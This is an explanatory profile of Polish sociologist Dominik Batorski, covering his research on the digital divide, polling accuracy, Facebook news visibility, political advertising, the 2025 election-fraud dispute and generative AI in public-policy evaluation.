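# Dominik Batorski on artificial intelligence, society and public policy in Poland

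## Career and research on internet use in Poland

Dominik Batorski is a Polish sociologist and data scientist who studies how digital technology, and more recently artificial intelligence, changes people's behaviour, markets and public institutions. He is an assistant professor at the University of Warsaw's Interdisciplinary Centre for Mathematical and Computational Modelling (ICM). According to his official ICM profile, *Dominik Batorski, PhD, DSc*, he co-edited a 2025 book on generative AI in the evaluation of public policy, and in 2026 he joined the Future Council, which advises Poland's prime minister on innovation and technology.

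Those posts mean his opinions on AI can reach Polish officials. He also has an audience among the people who build and run AI systems. Polish Science described him as an organiser of the Data Science Warsaw meetups, and he chairs the programme boards of two conferences, the Data Science Summit and its AI and machine learning edition. Most of his publications, though, are about measuring society, and only a few are about building models. He received an InfoStat prize in 2008, a Silver Cross of Merit in 2009, and the Marek Car Award, for work on the information society, in 2020.

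His field is computational social science, the study of society through large digital datasets and computer models, often combined with surveys. *LandCover.ai* (Boguszewski, Batorski and colleagues, 2020), on the technical side of the field, presents a collection of aerial photographs for training software to map land. The project began with the problem of checking farm subsidies. These depend on what a parcel of land contains, so the paying agency has to spot new buildings, trees, water and roads that do not qualify. Staff do this largely by eye over more than 312,000 km², which takes months, and the team put the error level above 30% on average over several years. One of the co-authors worked at the Polish agency for the restructuring and modernisation of agriculture.

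The team chose 41 photographs from all regions of the country, covering 216.27 km² at 25 or 50 centimetres per pixel. Annotators outlined buildings, woodlands, water and roads by hand, and a second person reviewed every finished piece. The team then cut the photographs into 10,674 small squares, trained a neural network on 70% of them and kept 15% for the final test. For each class of land, they divided the area that both the network and the annotators had marked by the area that either had marked. The average over the four classes and the background, called the "mean intersection over union", was 85.56% for the best version. It scored 94.39% on water and 68.74% on roads, which are so narrow that a small error along the edge affects a large share of their area.

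That average probably overstates how well the network would do elsewhere, because the training and test squares came from the same 41 photographs. In *A Self-Supervised Approach to Land Cover Segmentation* (2023), another team used the photographs without their labels to train a model that learns to divide up a scene without human annotation.

Batorski also has a commercial post as Chief Scientist of Sotrender, a social media analytics company founded by two other people. The company introduced him to its customers under that title in July 2014 (Sotrender 2014) and still listed him under it on a page that mentions projects from 2025. According to Sotrender's *Make smarter marketing moves with social media insights*, its main product is a tool that marketers use to track their posts and advertisements and compare themselves with competitors. Its research unit sells custom studies, including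 work on public sentiment and election campaigns for universities and public bodies, and holds more than a petabyte of past data from Facebook, X, TikTok, Telegram and other platforms. Its customers include NASK, a national research institute whose scientific council Batorski sat on in 2023 and 2024. His tie to a company that sells platform data is also relevant to his publications on Facebook and elections.

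### Social Diagnosis and the digital divide

Batorski began writing about the internet when most Poles did not use it. In a 2005 article he asked whether it would reduce social inequality or deepen it. He argued that unequal access mattered for people's chances in life because the internet was becoming a way to reach knowledge, education, jobs and medical information. He also considered the quality of access, people's skills and what they did online. These differences are part of the digital divide in its wide sense, the gap between people who use digital technology, or use it well, and those who do not.

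His evidence came from Social Diagnosis (Diagnoza Społeczna), a repeated survey of Polish households. Batorski (2006) explained in *Rozwój społeczeństwa informacyjnego na Mazowszu w świetle Raportu Diagnoza Społeczna 2005* that it was a panel survey, which interviewed the same households in rounds in 2000, 2003 and 2005. The head of the household gave an interview, and everyone aged 16 or over answered a separate questionnaire. Collecting both household and individual answers matters for studying the digital divide, because a person may live in a home with a connection but not use it. The 2015 round had 22,199 respondents from a stratified probability sample, according to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Czapinski (2015)*. Batorski helped to design that round as one of nine members of the Council for Social Monitoring, whom Kotowska (2015) lists in *Rynek pracy i wykluczenie społeczne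 w kontekście percepcji Polaków*.

Batorski's fullest account of the early results is *Polacy i nowe technologie* ("Poles and new technologies"), a set of slides from July 2007 that went online in 2018. By 2007 more than half of households had a computer. Of those, 73% had the internet, up from 57.5% in 2005 and 50% in 2003.

Internet users are harder to count than machines because some people stop going online. Nearly 13% of those who had used the internet in 2005 had stopped by 2007. They made up 4.1% of the population aged 16 and over, which implies that about a third of that population was online in 2005. Growth in the total therefore understated the number of new users.

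Polls by CBOS, Poland's public opinion research centre, whose council Batorski now chairs, show the longer trend. CBOS found 17% of Poles online in 2002. The share was 44% in March 2008, seven points more than a year earlier, according to CBOS's *Polacy w sieci*. CBOS's *Internauci 2015* (2015) reported that 64% of adults went online at least once a week. The definitions vary, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

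Internet use in Poland varied most by age. In May 2013, CBOS found that 93% of 18- to 24-year-olds used the internet, compared with 59% of those aged 45 to 54 and 11% of those aged 65 and over. Batorski reported fewer computers and internet connections in small towns and villages. He also noted that less educated users turned to computers mainly for entertainment, while better educated users spent more of their time on practical tasks connected with work, a difference that could persist even if everyone were online.

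Cost was one reason people stayed offline. In 2007, almost 20% of households wanted a computer but could not afford one, and households that had a computer but no internet often blamed cost or the lack of a technical connection. An earlier CBOS report, from around 2004, when only 21% of adults had the internet at home, also emphasized the lack of computers and lines and the high cost of connections.

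Batorski nevertheless considered motivation the most important factor. He titled one slide "Access is not everything" and pointed to a very large group of people who had a computer and the internet at home but used neither. People who had stopped using the internet also fit his view, since most of them had presumably had some access. Neither fact is conclusive, because a grandmother counts as having access even if a schoolchild has the only computer in the flat, and people may stop using the internet because they left the job or school that provided it.

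Both accounts can be right for different years. When connections are scarce, many people who want one go without, but as connections become common, those still offline are increasingly people who see no use for the internet or do not know how to use it. *Badanie osób powyżej 50 roku życia 2013*, a survey of Poles aged 50 and over, fits that pattern, as respondents' main reasons for not using a computer were lack of skills and lack of need. Some who said they had no need may have had other reasons, since it is easier to tell an interviewer that you have no use for a computer than that you cannot afford one or are afraid of looking foolish.

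Batorski applied these findings to online public services. In 2007, 36% of households with the internet and 77% of those without it wanted no such services. He advised the state to plan around real demand, allow for limited access and weak skills, and encourage people to deal with offices electronically. He also thought that offering services would create demand for them, and that existing interest already justified a start. The survey supports his planning advice well but gives much less support to these last two claims, because people's interest in a service they have never tried is a poor guide to whether they will use it.

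His broader conclusion was that using technology "brings measurable effects", and his main evidence was income. Between 2005 and 2007 the personal income of computer users rose by an average of 273.5 złoty, compared with 105.5 złoty for everyone else. When Batorski controlled for education, place of residence, occupational status, age and sex, the predicted advantage in income growth was 176 złoty, slightly more than the raw gap of 168. Users were also promoted more often and gained more new qualifications.

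This is better evidence than most correlations because it tracks changes in income rather than comparing levels at one time, and because the controls weaken the objection that computer users were simply younger and better educated. But the controls cannot capture ambition or the fortunes of particular employers. Higher pay may also lead to computer use, as when a clerk gets a better-paid desk job that comes with a computer. And even if computers did raise the incomes of people who took them up unprompted, a programme to bring reluctant pensioners online would reach a very different group. Testing whether it worked would require offering training to randomly chosen non-users and comparing them with the rest.

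In November 2012, *Diagnoza i rekomendacje w obszarze kompetencji cyfrowych społeczeństwa i przeciwdziałania wykluczeniu cyfrowemu* (Batorski and Płoszaj, 2012) addressed digital skills and digital exclusion in the planning of public support for 2014–2020.

### Survey quality

The findings of Social Diagnosis depend on the assumption that people who answer the survey resemble those who do not. Batorski's recent work largely examines whether that assumption still holds. He has chaired the council of CBOS since 2024. By law, CBOS must run at least 12 surveys a year, on topics including party preferences and attitudes to public institutions, and share the results with the state and the public.

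Elections give pollsters a rare chance to check whether they were right. Sadowski and Batorski (2025) used Poland's 2025 presidential election to test CBOS polling data in *Reprezentatywność i trafność prognostyczna danych sondażowych CBOS w kontekście wyborów prezydenckich*. CBOS published its forecast on 15 May, three days before the first round, so nobody could adjust it to fit the result.

The forecast combined two CBOS polls that sought a representative sample in different ways. For the first, CBOS drew people at random from the PESEL population register and let them choose between a visit, a telephone call and a web form; 1,080 took part. The random draw should guard against bias. For the second, it dialled random telephone numbers, conducted a small share of interviews online, and used quotas to reach 1,001 respondents whose make-up resembled the country's. The two polls miss different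 people, because the register has out-of-date addresses and lists emigrants, while the telephone sample attracts people who are keener to give an opinion.

Sadowski and Batorski treated non-response as happening in stages. A person has to be in the register or reachable by telephone, then agree to take part, then answer the question about voting, and at each stage the people who drop out differ from those who stay. The researchers corrected for this in two ways. Weighting gives more influence to respondents from underrepresented groups; for the telephone poll it used eight characteristics, including how people said they had voted in 2023. Imputation accounts for respondents who would not name a candidate. A statistical model estimates the probability of each answer from the person's age, region, churchgoing, political self-placement and similar facts, so one such respondent might count as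 half a vote for one candidate and smaller fractions for others. Leaving these respondents out would mean assuming that they vote like everybody else, but older CBOS data indicated that supporters of opposition parties were more likely to avoid the survey or the question.

The corrections greatly changed the figures for the four leading right-wing and centrist names among the forecast's largest errors and highest scores (in per cent, among people who said they would vote).

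| Candidate | Register poll, raw | Telephone poll, raw | Published forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafał Trzaskowski | 29.5 | 38.7 | 32.7 | 31.4 |
| Karol Nawrocki | 23.7 | 20.9 | 27.5 | 29.5 |
| Sławomir Mentzen | 11.1 | 13.8 | 13.7 | 14.8 |
| Grzegorz Braun | 3.3 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 6.3 |
| No answer | 20.2 | 7.4 | – | – |

The raw telephone figures showed Trzaskowski almost 18 points ahead of Nawrocki, but he finished 1.9 points ahead. The errors in the published forecast added up to 10.6 percentage points across all 13 candidates, and the largest was 2 points. Each poll alone was somewhat less accurate even after correction, with total errors of 13 and 12.8 points, and neither method was clearly better.

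The second round was a less demanding test. CBOS ran only a telephone poll, and its estimate put Trzaskowski ahead by 50.3% to 49.7%. Nawrocki won with 50.9%. Sadowski and Batorski considered this acceptable because the error of 1.2 points was well inside the margin, and CBOS had warned before the vote that it could not name the winner with much confidence. Their assessment is fair, but the margin was more than four points either way, so almost any plausible result in such a close race would have passed. Both men also sit on the council of CBOS, which raises a concern about their independence. The forecast was published before the vote, which largely answers that concern, though one election is still a small sample.

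They recommended that pollsters who publish a share of undecided voters explain that these people are not a uniform group and often have leanings. They also recommended that CBOS recalibrate its telephone quotas and study the gaps in the register. They expected the 2023 vote to become a less reliable basis for weighting as memories of it fade, which means the method that worked in 2025 will need rebuilding for later elections.

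In 2026 Batorski joined the Methods Advisory Board of the European Social Survey, which has tracked attitudes and behaviour in more than thirty countries since 2001. According to ICM UW's *Dominik Batorski Appointed to the Methods Advisory Board*, the board's work includes standardising survey tools and measurement procedures so that answers can be compared across countries.

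## Facebook, elections and misinformation

Batorski's research on Facebook uses records of users' activity, such as posts, reactions and advertisements, rather than the self-reports his surveys rely on. The largest of these studies is about the power of Facebook's owner, Meta, over the news. Meta announced in February 2021 that it would test showing users less political content. It extended the policy worldwide in July 2022 and dropped it in January 2025.

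In *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) measured how the visibility of American news on Facebook changed in those years. Batorski is the third of the four authors, and the data came through Sotrender, where he is Chief Scientist. They collected 5,243,302 posts that 40 news organisations published between January 2016 and February 2025, and the 7.9 billion reactions to them. For comparison, they used about 396,000 posts from 21 non-news pages, including those of Walmart, Netflix and the National Football League. They used reactions to estimate visibility, after checking them against view counts.

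The team used a program, which was not given the dates of Meta's algorithm changes, to search the weekly figures for dates when the pattern of reactions shifted. It found 11, which split the nine years into 12 periods. The team then estimated how many reactions a typical outlet's post received in each period, so that a few very large publishers would not skew the result. The estimate was 2,397 between April 2020 and March 2021. It fell to 1,185 in the period beginning in April 2022 and to 520 in the one beginning in June 2023, a drop of 78% from the peak. Reactions to the non-news pages rose by 78% over the same years.

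Measuring from the peak makes the fall look larger, because the peak covered both the first year of the pandemic and a presidential election. In the two years before the peak, a typical post drew 1,551 reactions, and the fall from that level is still about two-thirds.

### Was the algorithm the cause?

Reactions fell even though outlets kept posting at a steady rate, and weekly changes in posting had almost no correlation with changes in reactions. Facebook's American user numbers grew, and the share of Americans who used it for news rose from 28% to 32%. Surveys found that interest in news declined, but only by 7 to 10%, and visits to the websites of some of the same outlets fell only slightly.

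The non-news pages help to rule out anything that affected Facebook as a whole. For each period, the team divided the change in reactions to news by the change in reactions to the other pages:

effect = (news now ÷ news before) ÷ (non-news now ÷ non-news before)

A ratio of 1 means that reactions to news and reactions to other pages changed by the same proportion. In the period from April 2022, reactions to news fell to 0.66 of their previous level while reactions to other pages rose to 1.49 times theirs, a ratio of 0.44. The ratio for the period from mid-2023 is 0.43. Neither figure is likely to be due to chance.

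This calculation assumes that news and non-news would have moved in proportion if Meta had not changed the algorithm. The team tested this assumption on the years before the policy and found no significant difference between the trends. But the test is weak because there were only 21 comparison pages. For the period around the 2016 election, for example, the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.69 to 2.99, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

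The comparison pages may also have gained from the policy, since a feed with less news has more room for posts about Netflix and football. If so, dividing the change for news pages by the change for the comparison pages counts part of the same effect twice. This would not affect the 78% fall, but it would affect the team's larger estimate, that news ended up with only about 12% of the reactions it would have had if it had followed the same trend as the other pages.

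Matching the shifts to particular decisions by Meta is harder still. The team compiled 399 announced changes, roughly one every eight days, so almost any date has one nearby. Their best estimate for the final shift, when reactions to news nearly doubled, is 9 December 2024, a month before Meta announced the end of the policy. The margin of error includes the announcement, but Donald Trump also returned to office at about the same time.

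Outside data therefore cannot prove that the algorithm caused the whole fall, and Talaga and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. But they make a strong case that the algorithm caused a large part of the fall, because Meta had said it would reduce this kind of content and the fall was specific to news. Determining the size of the effect would require Meta's records of what it displayed, or an experiment in which Meta applied the policy to randomly chosen users.

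The policy seems to have affected unreliable sources most. Reactions fell by about 86% for low-quality outlets, 79% for high-quality ones and 65% for those in between. The team worried that people who saw less news would know less and be easier to mislead, but did not measure either effect.

Batorski also studied, with two of the same colleagues, whether negative news gets more engagement on Facebook. For *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement*, Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak (2025) trained software to label 6.08 million posts by 97 news organisations in six countries, including 17 in Poland. They estimated that 12.6% of posts were negative, and that these drew about 15% fewer reactions and 13% fewer comments than the rest. They found no clear overall difference in shares. This is good evidence against the idea that established news outlets get more engagement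 from negative posts, but the study does not cover politicians, anonymous pages or ordinary users.

ICM UW lists an earlier article by Batorski and Grzywińska on Facebook as a place for public debate, the 2018 journal article *Three dimensions of the public sphere on Facebook*.

### Political advertising in Poland

The Batory Foundation, which publishes research on elections and democracy, has published most of Batorski's Polish work on platforms. He wrote *Media społecznościowe i wybory* ("Social media and elections") with Izdebski, a lawyer and expert at the foundation. The paper, published in June 2023, four months before a parliamentary election, examined the fear that parties would manipulate voters through microtargeting, or sending tailored messages to narrow groups (Batorski and Izdebski, 2023).

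During the 2018 race for mayor of Warsaw, a Facebook page that mocked the candidate Rafał Trzaskowski aimed an advertisement at adults in and around the city who were interested in the newspaper *Gazeta Wyborcza*. These people were more likely than most to vote for Trzaskowski's party, and Batorski and Izdebski concluded that the advertisement was meant to keep some of them from voting. They thought it highly probable that people connected with a rival campaign ran the page.

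But they found little of this afterwards. In the 2019 parliamentary campaign, Facebook identified 17,673 advertisements by parties and candidates, worth 4.15 million złoty. None of the main party committees ran more than 498, whereas Trump's 2016 campaign had run between 50,000 and 100,000 at once. Batorski and Izdebski attributed this to small Polish budgets, European data protection and the public library of political advertisements that Facebook opened in 2019.

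In *Obraz kampanii w mediach społecznościowych* ("A picture of the campaign on social media"), Batorski, Rudź and colleagues (2024) made another count of political advertisements, this time for the 2023 election. They collected those they could identify on Meta's and Google's platforms between 8 August and 13 October. The parties ran nearly 31,000 and spent roughly 20 million złoty, an estimate because the platforms gave spending only in ranges. Fewer than 10% of the advertisements on Facebook and Instagram were for audiences of 10,000 people or fewer, and about 60% were for audiences of more than 100,000. The report headed its findings on narrow audiences "The myth of microtargeting". The two main parties spent the most money on attacks on each other's leaders.

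"Myth" is too strong, because we cannot tell who saw an advertisement from the size of its target audience. Batorski and Izdebski had themselves found that in 2019 women aged 18 to 24 saw advertisements urging people to vote almost ten times as often as men aged 35 to 44. Advertisers' choices explained part of the gap, but Facebook's algorithm also decided which members of a target group saw each advertisement, so a party can target a million people and reach only a narrow group of them.

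Advertisements are also the easiest part of an online campaign to count. In 2023 the far-right Confederation spent 834,000 złoty on them, about a ninth as much as the then-governing Law and Justice (PiS). Yet Confederation's unpaid posts drew more engagement than those of PiS and the main opposition group, Civic Coalition, combined. Pages with no official tie to a party can have more followers than the parties' own. One, SokzBuraka, had more than a million in 2023, compared with 380,000 for PiS.

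Batorski and Izdebski's recommendations went beyond advertising. They wanted oversight of political spending by channels with audiences comparable to those of traditional media. They did not want the state to police ordinary users, which they considered unworkable and likely to require more surveillance. They also asked for electronic campaign accounts that the National Electoral Commission could check automatically, and for platforms to make unpaid political communication easier to examine. Batorski and colleagues added that platforms should standardise their advertising data.

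Fundacja Batorego's *Obraz kampanii prezydenckiej* (2025) lists Sotrender as the foundation's partner in these campaign studies, so Sotrender could benefit from that last proposal. The proposal is still sensible, because anyone checking how much a party spent would find the same vague ranges.

### Allegations of fraud in 2025

Nawrocki won the second round of the 2025 presidential election by about 370,000 votes out of more than 20 million, according to Cross-Border Talks' *Tusk, Nawrocki, and the Ballot* (2025). It then emerged that several polling-station commissions had entered the two candidates' totals the wrong way round. In a widely reported analysis, Krzysztof Kontek identified 3,679 commissions with anomalies in Nawrocki's favour, or 5,453 on a looser definition. Batorski responded on 18 June on the website MamPrawoWiedzieć, in an article whose title translates as "Electoral anomalies?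 Probably not".

Batorski, Flis and Szulc (2025) published a fuller reply in July, *Fałszerstwa czy fałszywe alarmy?* ("Fraud or false alarms?"). They reasoned that a commission's first-round result should closely predict its second-round result. They excluded hospitals, prisons, foreign polling stations, very small commissions and outliers that could distort the calculation, then fitted a statistical model to the remaining 29,599 commissions. The model estimated how each first-round candidate's votes split in the second round. For example, it assigned 87 of every 100 votes for Sławomir Mentzen to Nawrocki and 13 to Trzaskowski. It also accounted for changes in turnout and for people voting away from home.

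The model accounted for more than 99% of the variation in each candidate's votes, so large errors stood out. Commission 95 in Kraków reported 540 votes for Trzaskowski and 1,132 for Nawrocki, while the model predicted 1,133 and 539, almost exactly the reverse.

Across the country, results at 138 commissions differed from the prediction by more than three standard deviations, a common threshold for unusual results. Chance alone would produce about 86. Trzaskowski did better than predicted in 89 of them, by a total of 7,727 votes, and Nawrocki did better in 49, by 5,512. A more sensitive rule flagged 668 commissions where Trzaskowski did better than predicted and 661 where Nawrocki did. Even if every excess vote for Nawrocki under that rule belonged to Trzaskowski, Nawrocki's margin would shrink by only about 53,000 votes.

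Kontek had compared each commission with its neighbours instead. Batorski and colleagues objected that neighbours often vote differently, and pointed to two commissions in one Kraków school, one serving old houses and the other new estates. Kontek had also searched only for anomalies that helped Nawrocki, so he could not tell whether errors in the other direction cancelled them out. More than half of his flags came from a criterion that marked any commission Nawrocki won in a group where the median result favoured Trzaskowski. If Nawrocki's shares in nine neighbouring commissions were 45, 46, 47, 48, 49, 51, 52, 53 and 54%, the median would be 49%, and all four commissions above 50% would count as anomalies although nothing about them is odd.

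These objections are convincing, but the model has limits too. Batorski and his co-authors acknowledged that it could not detect an organised fraud spread evenly over most commissions, because the fraud would become part of the normal pattern. They considered such a fraud extremely unlikely, since more than a quarter of a million people counted the votes. The model also misses small errors, such as 13 invalid ballots that a commission in Katowice had credited to the candidates. Because it takes the first-round results as given, it would struggle to detect a commission that cheated in the same way in both rounds.

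A recount is better evidence because it examines the ballots themselves. Charter 97's *Poland Announces Results Of Recount Of Votes In Presidential Election* (2025) reported that prosecutors identified 250 suspect commissions and that the recount left the national result virtually unchanged.

The errors still mattered for public trust. In Fundacja Batorego's *Stanowisko Członków Zespołu Ekspertów Wyborczych przy Fundacji im. Stefana Batorego* (2025), members of the foundation's team of election experts called the errors glaring, whatever their scale, and wanted a deeper investigation. Batorski, Flis and Szulc asked for a systematic check for swapped totals before officials publish results. In a CBOS (2025) poll in early July, 35% of adults thought irregularities could have affected Nawrocki's victory, while 60% thought it improbable.

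### Deepfakes, bots and recommendation algorithms

In the June 2023 report, Batorski and Izdebski wrote that the spread of generative AI was increasing the threat of election disinformation. They expected deepfakes, such as realistic but fabricated recordings of politicians, to complicate court cases about campaign lies. Polish courts must rule on such cases within 24 hours, but the two doubted that any ruling could stop a falsehood already circulating on social media. They called for courts to prepare and for a debate on whether existing law was adequate.

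They also worried about artificially generated posts and "reach farms", which make content look more popular than it is. They thought Meta and Google dealt poorly with false information, especially in languages such as Polish, and that short videos would make the problem worse because software analyses video less well than text.

The studies described above counted reactions, advertisements and votes. They did not estimate how many posts came from AI systems or bots, or test whether a deepfake changed anyone's mind. The warnings were reasonable forecasts, but they have less support than his findings on news and advertising.

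In 2023 Batorski and Izdebski wrote that social media recommendation algorithms took no account of a source's credibility, so anonymous pages competed on equal terms with reputable media. The American data in his later research suggest otherwise, at least for Facebook, where low-quality outlets lost the most reactions after 2021. The claim may hold better in Poland, if moderation in Polish is as weak as he and Izdebski said.

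Generative AI could also make his reassuring findings on microtargeting out of date. He and Izdebski partly attributed the lack of tailored advertising in Poland to small budgets, and writing a thousand versions of a message now costs very little. The 2023 campaign took place less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, too early to show whether Polish parties would use generative AI to tailor their advertising.

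## Generative AI in public offices, jobs and education

Batorski's fullest work on generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or code on request, is a book for Polish officials, *Generatywna AI w badaniach* ("Generative AI in research") (Olejniczak, Batorski and Pokorski, 2025). Its 16 contributors show how such software could help with policy evaluation, which is research into whether a public programme works and how to improve it. The Polish Agency for Enterprise Development (PARP), a government agency, published the book. Batorski edited it with Karol Olejniczak, a professor of public policy at SWPS University, and Jacek Pokorski, a deputy director of PARP's analysis department. The three wrote the introduction and conclusion together.

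They describe generative AI as a general-purpose technology that, like electricity, has wide and lasting effects on the economy and society. Because it is also spreading very fast, they want evaluators to find out soon what it can do for them. They think evaluators can use it to improve public programmes if they experiment systematically and study both its uses and its limits.

### How the models work, and why users should know

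The editors think that to use AI models well, officials need to understand how developers train them. The editors compare AI to early cars and computers, whose users had to know something about how the machines worked, although today's drivers do not.

Most of the book is about large language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer text. The model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a long list of numbers that reflects its meaning, so "cat" and "dog" get similar lists. A mechanism called attention then weighs how the words relate to each other. The editors illustrate this with two Polish sentences about a student who failed an exam, one ending "because was unprepared" and the other "because was difficult". Polish needs no pronoun there, so only the last word shows whether the verb refers to the student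 or the exam.

The model then gives every possible next token a probability. In the editors' example, a sentence begins "The cat is sitting on the", and the model gives "chair" a probability of 0.5, "windowsill" 0.3 and "tree" 0.1. The model draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of 0.2, the standard formula raises each probability to the fifth power and rescales the results, so "chair" would come up about 93% of the time.

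A model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and developers then adjust it using people's feedback on its answers. Jacek Szut and Bartosz Ledzion, who wrote the chapter on prompting, saw one effect of this training when they gave a model a file of official figures on pay in Polish municipalities. The model identified the wrong municipality as the best-paid. The one it chose was well outside the top three but had come first in several earlier surveys, which the model had picked up in training. A user who expects the model to work like a calculator would have no reason to check its answer.

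The editors go too far, though, when they write that models do not store literal fragments of their training texts. Models can reproduce some passages word for word, and an office should know this before it lets anyone train a model on its files. The editors' market survey is also out of date, since it stops in March 2025 with systems such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

### Trials before standards

Olejniczak and colleagues believe that people shape technology and that it does not determine its own use. They think people should first discover what it can do in particular tasks and organisations, because only then will they know enough to discuss standards. Batorski's surveys of internet use also suggest that technology does not determine how it is used, since people with the same equipment at home used it very differently or not at all.

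The editors therefore declined to propose criteria for judging the use of AI in evaluation, although the researcher Montrosse-Moorhead had proposed some in 2023. They thought it was too early, because the technology and people's expectations of it were still changing. For individual trials, they suggested asking whether the use is safe, ethical and productive.

There is a good case for this order because the contributors found that results depended on many small choices about the task, the tool, the prompts and the documents they supplied, which nobody could have settled in advance. Rules that officials write before they have used a tool may also address the wrong problem, since few people would have thought to include one about municipalities that used to pay well.

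But an office cannot get personal data back once an employee has pasted it into a chatbot on another company's server, so rules on confidential data, which the book covers in a chapter, have to come first. Trials also need criteria, because nobody can judge whether a use of AI is productive without deciding what counts as a good report and how many errors are tolerable. Evaluators in particular should want to decide this before the trial starts.

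The editors also recommend building a positive atmosphere around AI and communicating its benefits to win trust. This is odd advice for evaluators, who would probably earn more trust by publishing the failures too. Their call for standards on documenting and reporting the use of AI is more useful, though it fits poorly with the view that criteria can wait.

### ChatGPT against the experts

An early trial helped prompt the book. In the winter of 2023–2024, PARP's evaluation unit and the National Evaluation Unit, part of the ministry responsible for EU funds, tested the hypothesis that generative AI can produce results equivalent to the work of a team of experts. Batorski and his co-editors describe the trial, which he did not run, in their introduction.

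The task was to write a paper on the main challenges for EU cohesion policy, which funds regional development, with chapters on the green economy, digital transformation and social cohesion. More than 200 people contributed to the first version, through workshops at a conference in Łódź and specialists' work. A PARP employee produced the second with a few simple requests to ChatGPT, and it matched the first in structure and length. The editors do not say which version of ChatGPT the employee used. The experts' paper was not yet online, so the model could not have used it.

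The team then sent one of the two versions, chosen at random, to each of 169 people who had attended the conference or sat on the group that steers the evaluation of cohesion policy. None of them knew there was a second version. They rated the paper from 1 to 5 on how well it identified the challenges, how well it identified the tasks for cohesion policy, its completeness, the usefulness of its advice on evaluation, and its editing. Only 31 replied. The AI version averaged 4.3 to 4.4, depending on the chapter, and the experts' version 3.8 to 4.1.

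Olejniczak and colleagues write that this confirmed the hypothesis, but it is much weaker evidence than that. If the replies split evenly, each version had about 15 raters. If individual scores typically varied by 0.8 of a point, the margin of error on the gap would be nearly 0.6, about as large as the biggest gap between the reported averages. Chance could therefore explain the AI version's lead. Failing to show that the experts did better also would not establish that the two versions were equivalent.

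More raters would have helped with that, but the team would still have had only one pair of documents. A paper assembled from the contributions of 200 people may well read worse than one by a single writer, whether or not anyone uses AI. To separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of having a single writer, the team would have needed a third version, written by one employee without ChatGPT, and several papers of each kind on different subjects.

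The ratings are also weak evidence of accuracy. Readers can judge whether a paper seems relevant and complete, but they will rarely spot an invented statistic unless they look it up, which the team did not ask them to do.

In another test in the book, from July 2024, contributors asked seven AI tools for typologies of policy instruments to see whether they would cite a 1998 book that divides these instruments into carrots, sticks and sermons. ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both cited it but presented its one typology as two. Meta AI credited the relevant chapter to a different book. Elicit and Perplexity Pro, which look up sources before answering, passed, while two other tools of that kind relied on later summaries of the book. The contributors checked the answers against the original, but they tested only one question.

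The 2024 scores are out of date because models have improved greatly since then. The editors also concluded from the trial that a policy paper still needs social consensus, however good the text is, and that conclusion has held up better. Some of the 200 people may accept a list of priorities because they helped to write it, and a list written by ChatGPT would not have that advantage.

The editors return to this in their conclusion, worrying that heavy reliance on AI could cut out the conversation between researchers and the people a programme affects. They also see a possible benefit. Many people lack the time to read the evidence before a public discussion, and an AI assistant could summarise it in plain language, answer questions during the meeting and point out whose views are missing. They think the outcome depends on what evaluators do.

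The editors are less cautious about "synthetic stakeholders", simulated people that evaluators could use to anticipate what real stakeholders will want to know. A simulated farmer might help an evaluator draft better questions for farmers, but an office with a small budget could stop there and never ask the farmers. The editors' own warning about an "illusion of objectivity", in which precise-looking output hides errors and bias, applies here too.

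### PARP's own assistant

In its next, more modest trial, in August 2025, PARP tested an assistant to answer employees' questions about office matters. *Pilotaż wdrożenia AI w PARP* (Jędrzejowski, Teichert and Fedoruk, 2026) describes the assistant. Batorski was not an author, though Jędrzejowski had contributed to the 2025 book.

The team ran an open model, Qwen3-32B, on PARP's own computers, so the agency's data stayed on site. Because the model had not been trained on PARP's internal rules, the team used retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up relevant documents and adds them to the question. A second model turned each of about 1,000 intranet articles into a list of 4,096 numbers representing its meaning. The software converted each employee's question in the same way, found the five articles with the most similar lists and passed their text to the language model.

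The assistant took one to two minutes to answer a question. The team judged the answers correct in substance, with small language errors. One answer told an employee with a broken coffee machine to "overwrite" an email to the person in charge. But Jędrzejowski and colleagues do not report how many questions they tried or how many answers were right. They could have measured an error rate fairly easily with two hundred questions whose answers were known, because one version of the assistant was a script that could work through a prepared list by itself.

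The script searched the intranet every time. In the chat version that employees used, the model determined when to search and sometimes answered from its training alone. Employees had to ask explicitly for an answer based on PARP's documents to be sure of getting one. This supports the editors' argument that users should know how the technology works, because someone who does not is unlikely to think of adding that instruction. Making the search automatic is the better remedy, because employees would not have to remember to ask.

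Cost was one of the team's reasons for considering local hardware. Cloud licences for 500 people, at 80 złoty a month each, would cost 1.44 million złoty over three years. The team gave no comparable figure for running the model locally and said it was hard to tell which would be cheaper. PARP has since bought a dedicated server and plans more assistants for specific tasks, with each department keeping its own documents up to date.

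Jędrzejowski and colleagues want a human to make and justify the decision if an AI assistant is ever used to assess grant applications. This is sensible but may not be enough. Szut and Ledzion warn that people tend to accept a model's first answer uncritically, and an official with many drafted assessments to sign before a deadline will be under pressure to do so.

### Jobs

The book's forecasts about work mainly concern evaluators. Olejniczak and colleagues expect AI to take over part of the manual analysis of large datasets, leaving evaluators more time to design the research process and check the results. They also expect in-house evaluation units to become more important relative to outside contractors, a point they credit to Pokorski's earlier work. They do not estimate how many jobs this will create or remove. An agency that can produce its own literature review may stop buying one,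 so higher productivity at PARP could mean a lost contract for a research company.

Batorski studied knowledge workers with Wilczyńska and Torrent-Sellens, but their studies were published between 2016 and 2020, before ChatGPT. He does not appear to have published a forecast of AI's effects on the Polish labour market as a whole.

In *AI na polskim rynku pracy*, a report for the Polish Economic Institute, Korgul, Witczak and Święcicki (2024) compared the occupations in Poland most and least exposed to AI. According to TVP Info, about 3.68 million people work in the 20 most exposed occupations and about 1.66 million in the 20 least exposed. The most exposed group includes programmers, lawyers, secretaries, university teachers and some government officials.

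The research institute NASK gave a larger figure in *Generatywna sztuczna inteligencja a polski rynek pracy* (Troszyński, Berg and colleagues, 2025), estimating that 30.3% of jobs in Poland, about 5.08 million, have some exposure to generative AI. Poland's labour ministry, MRPiPS, cited this estimate.

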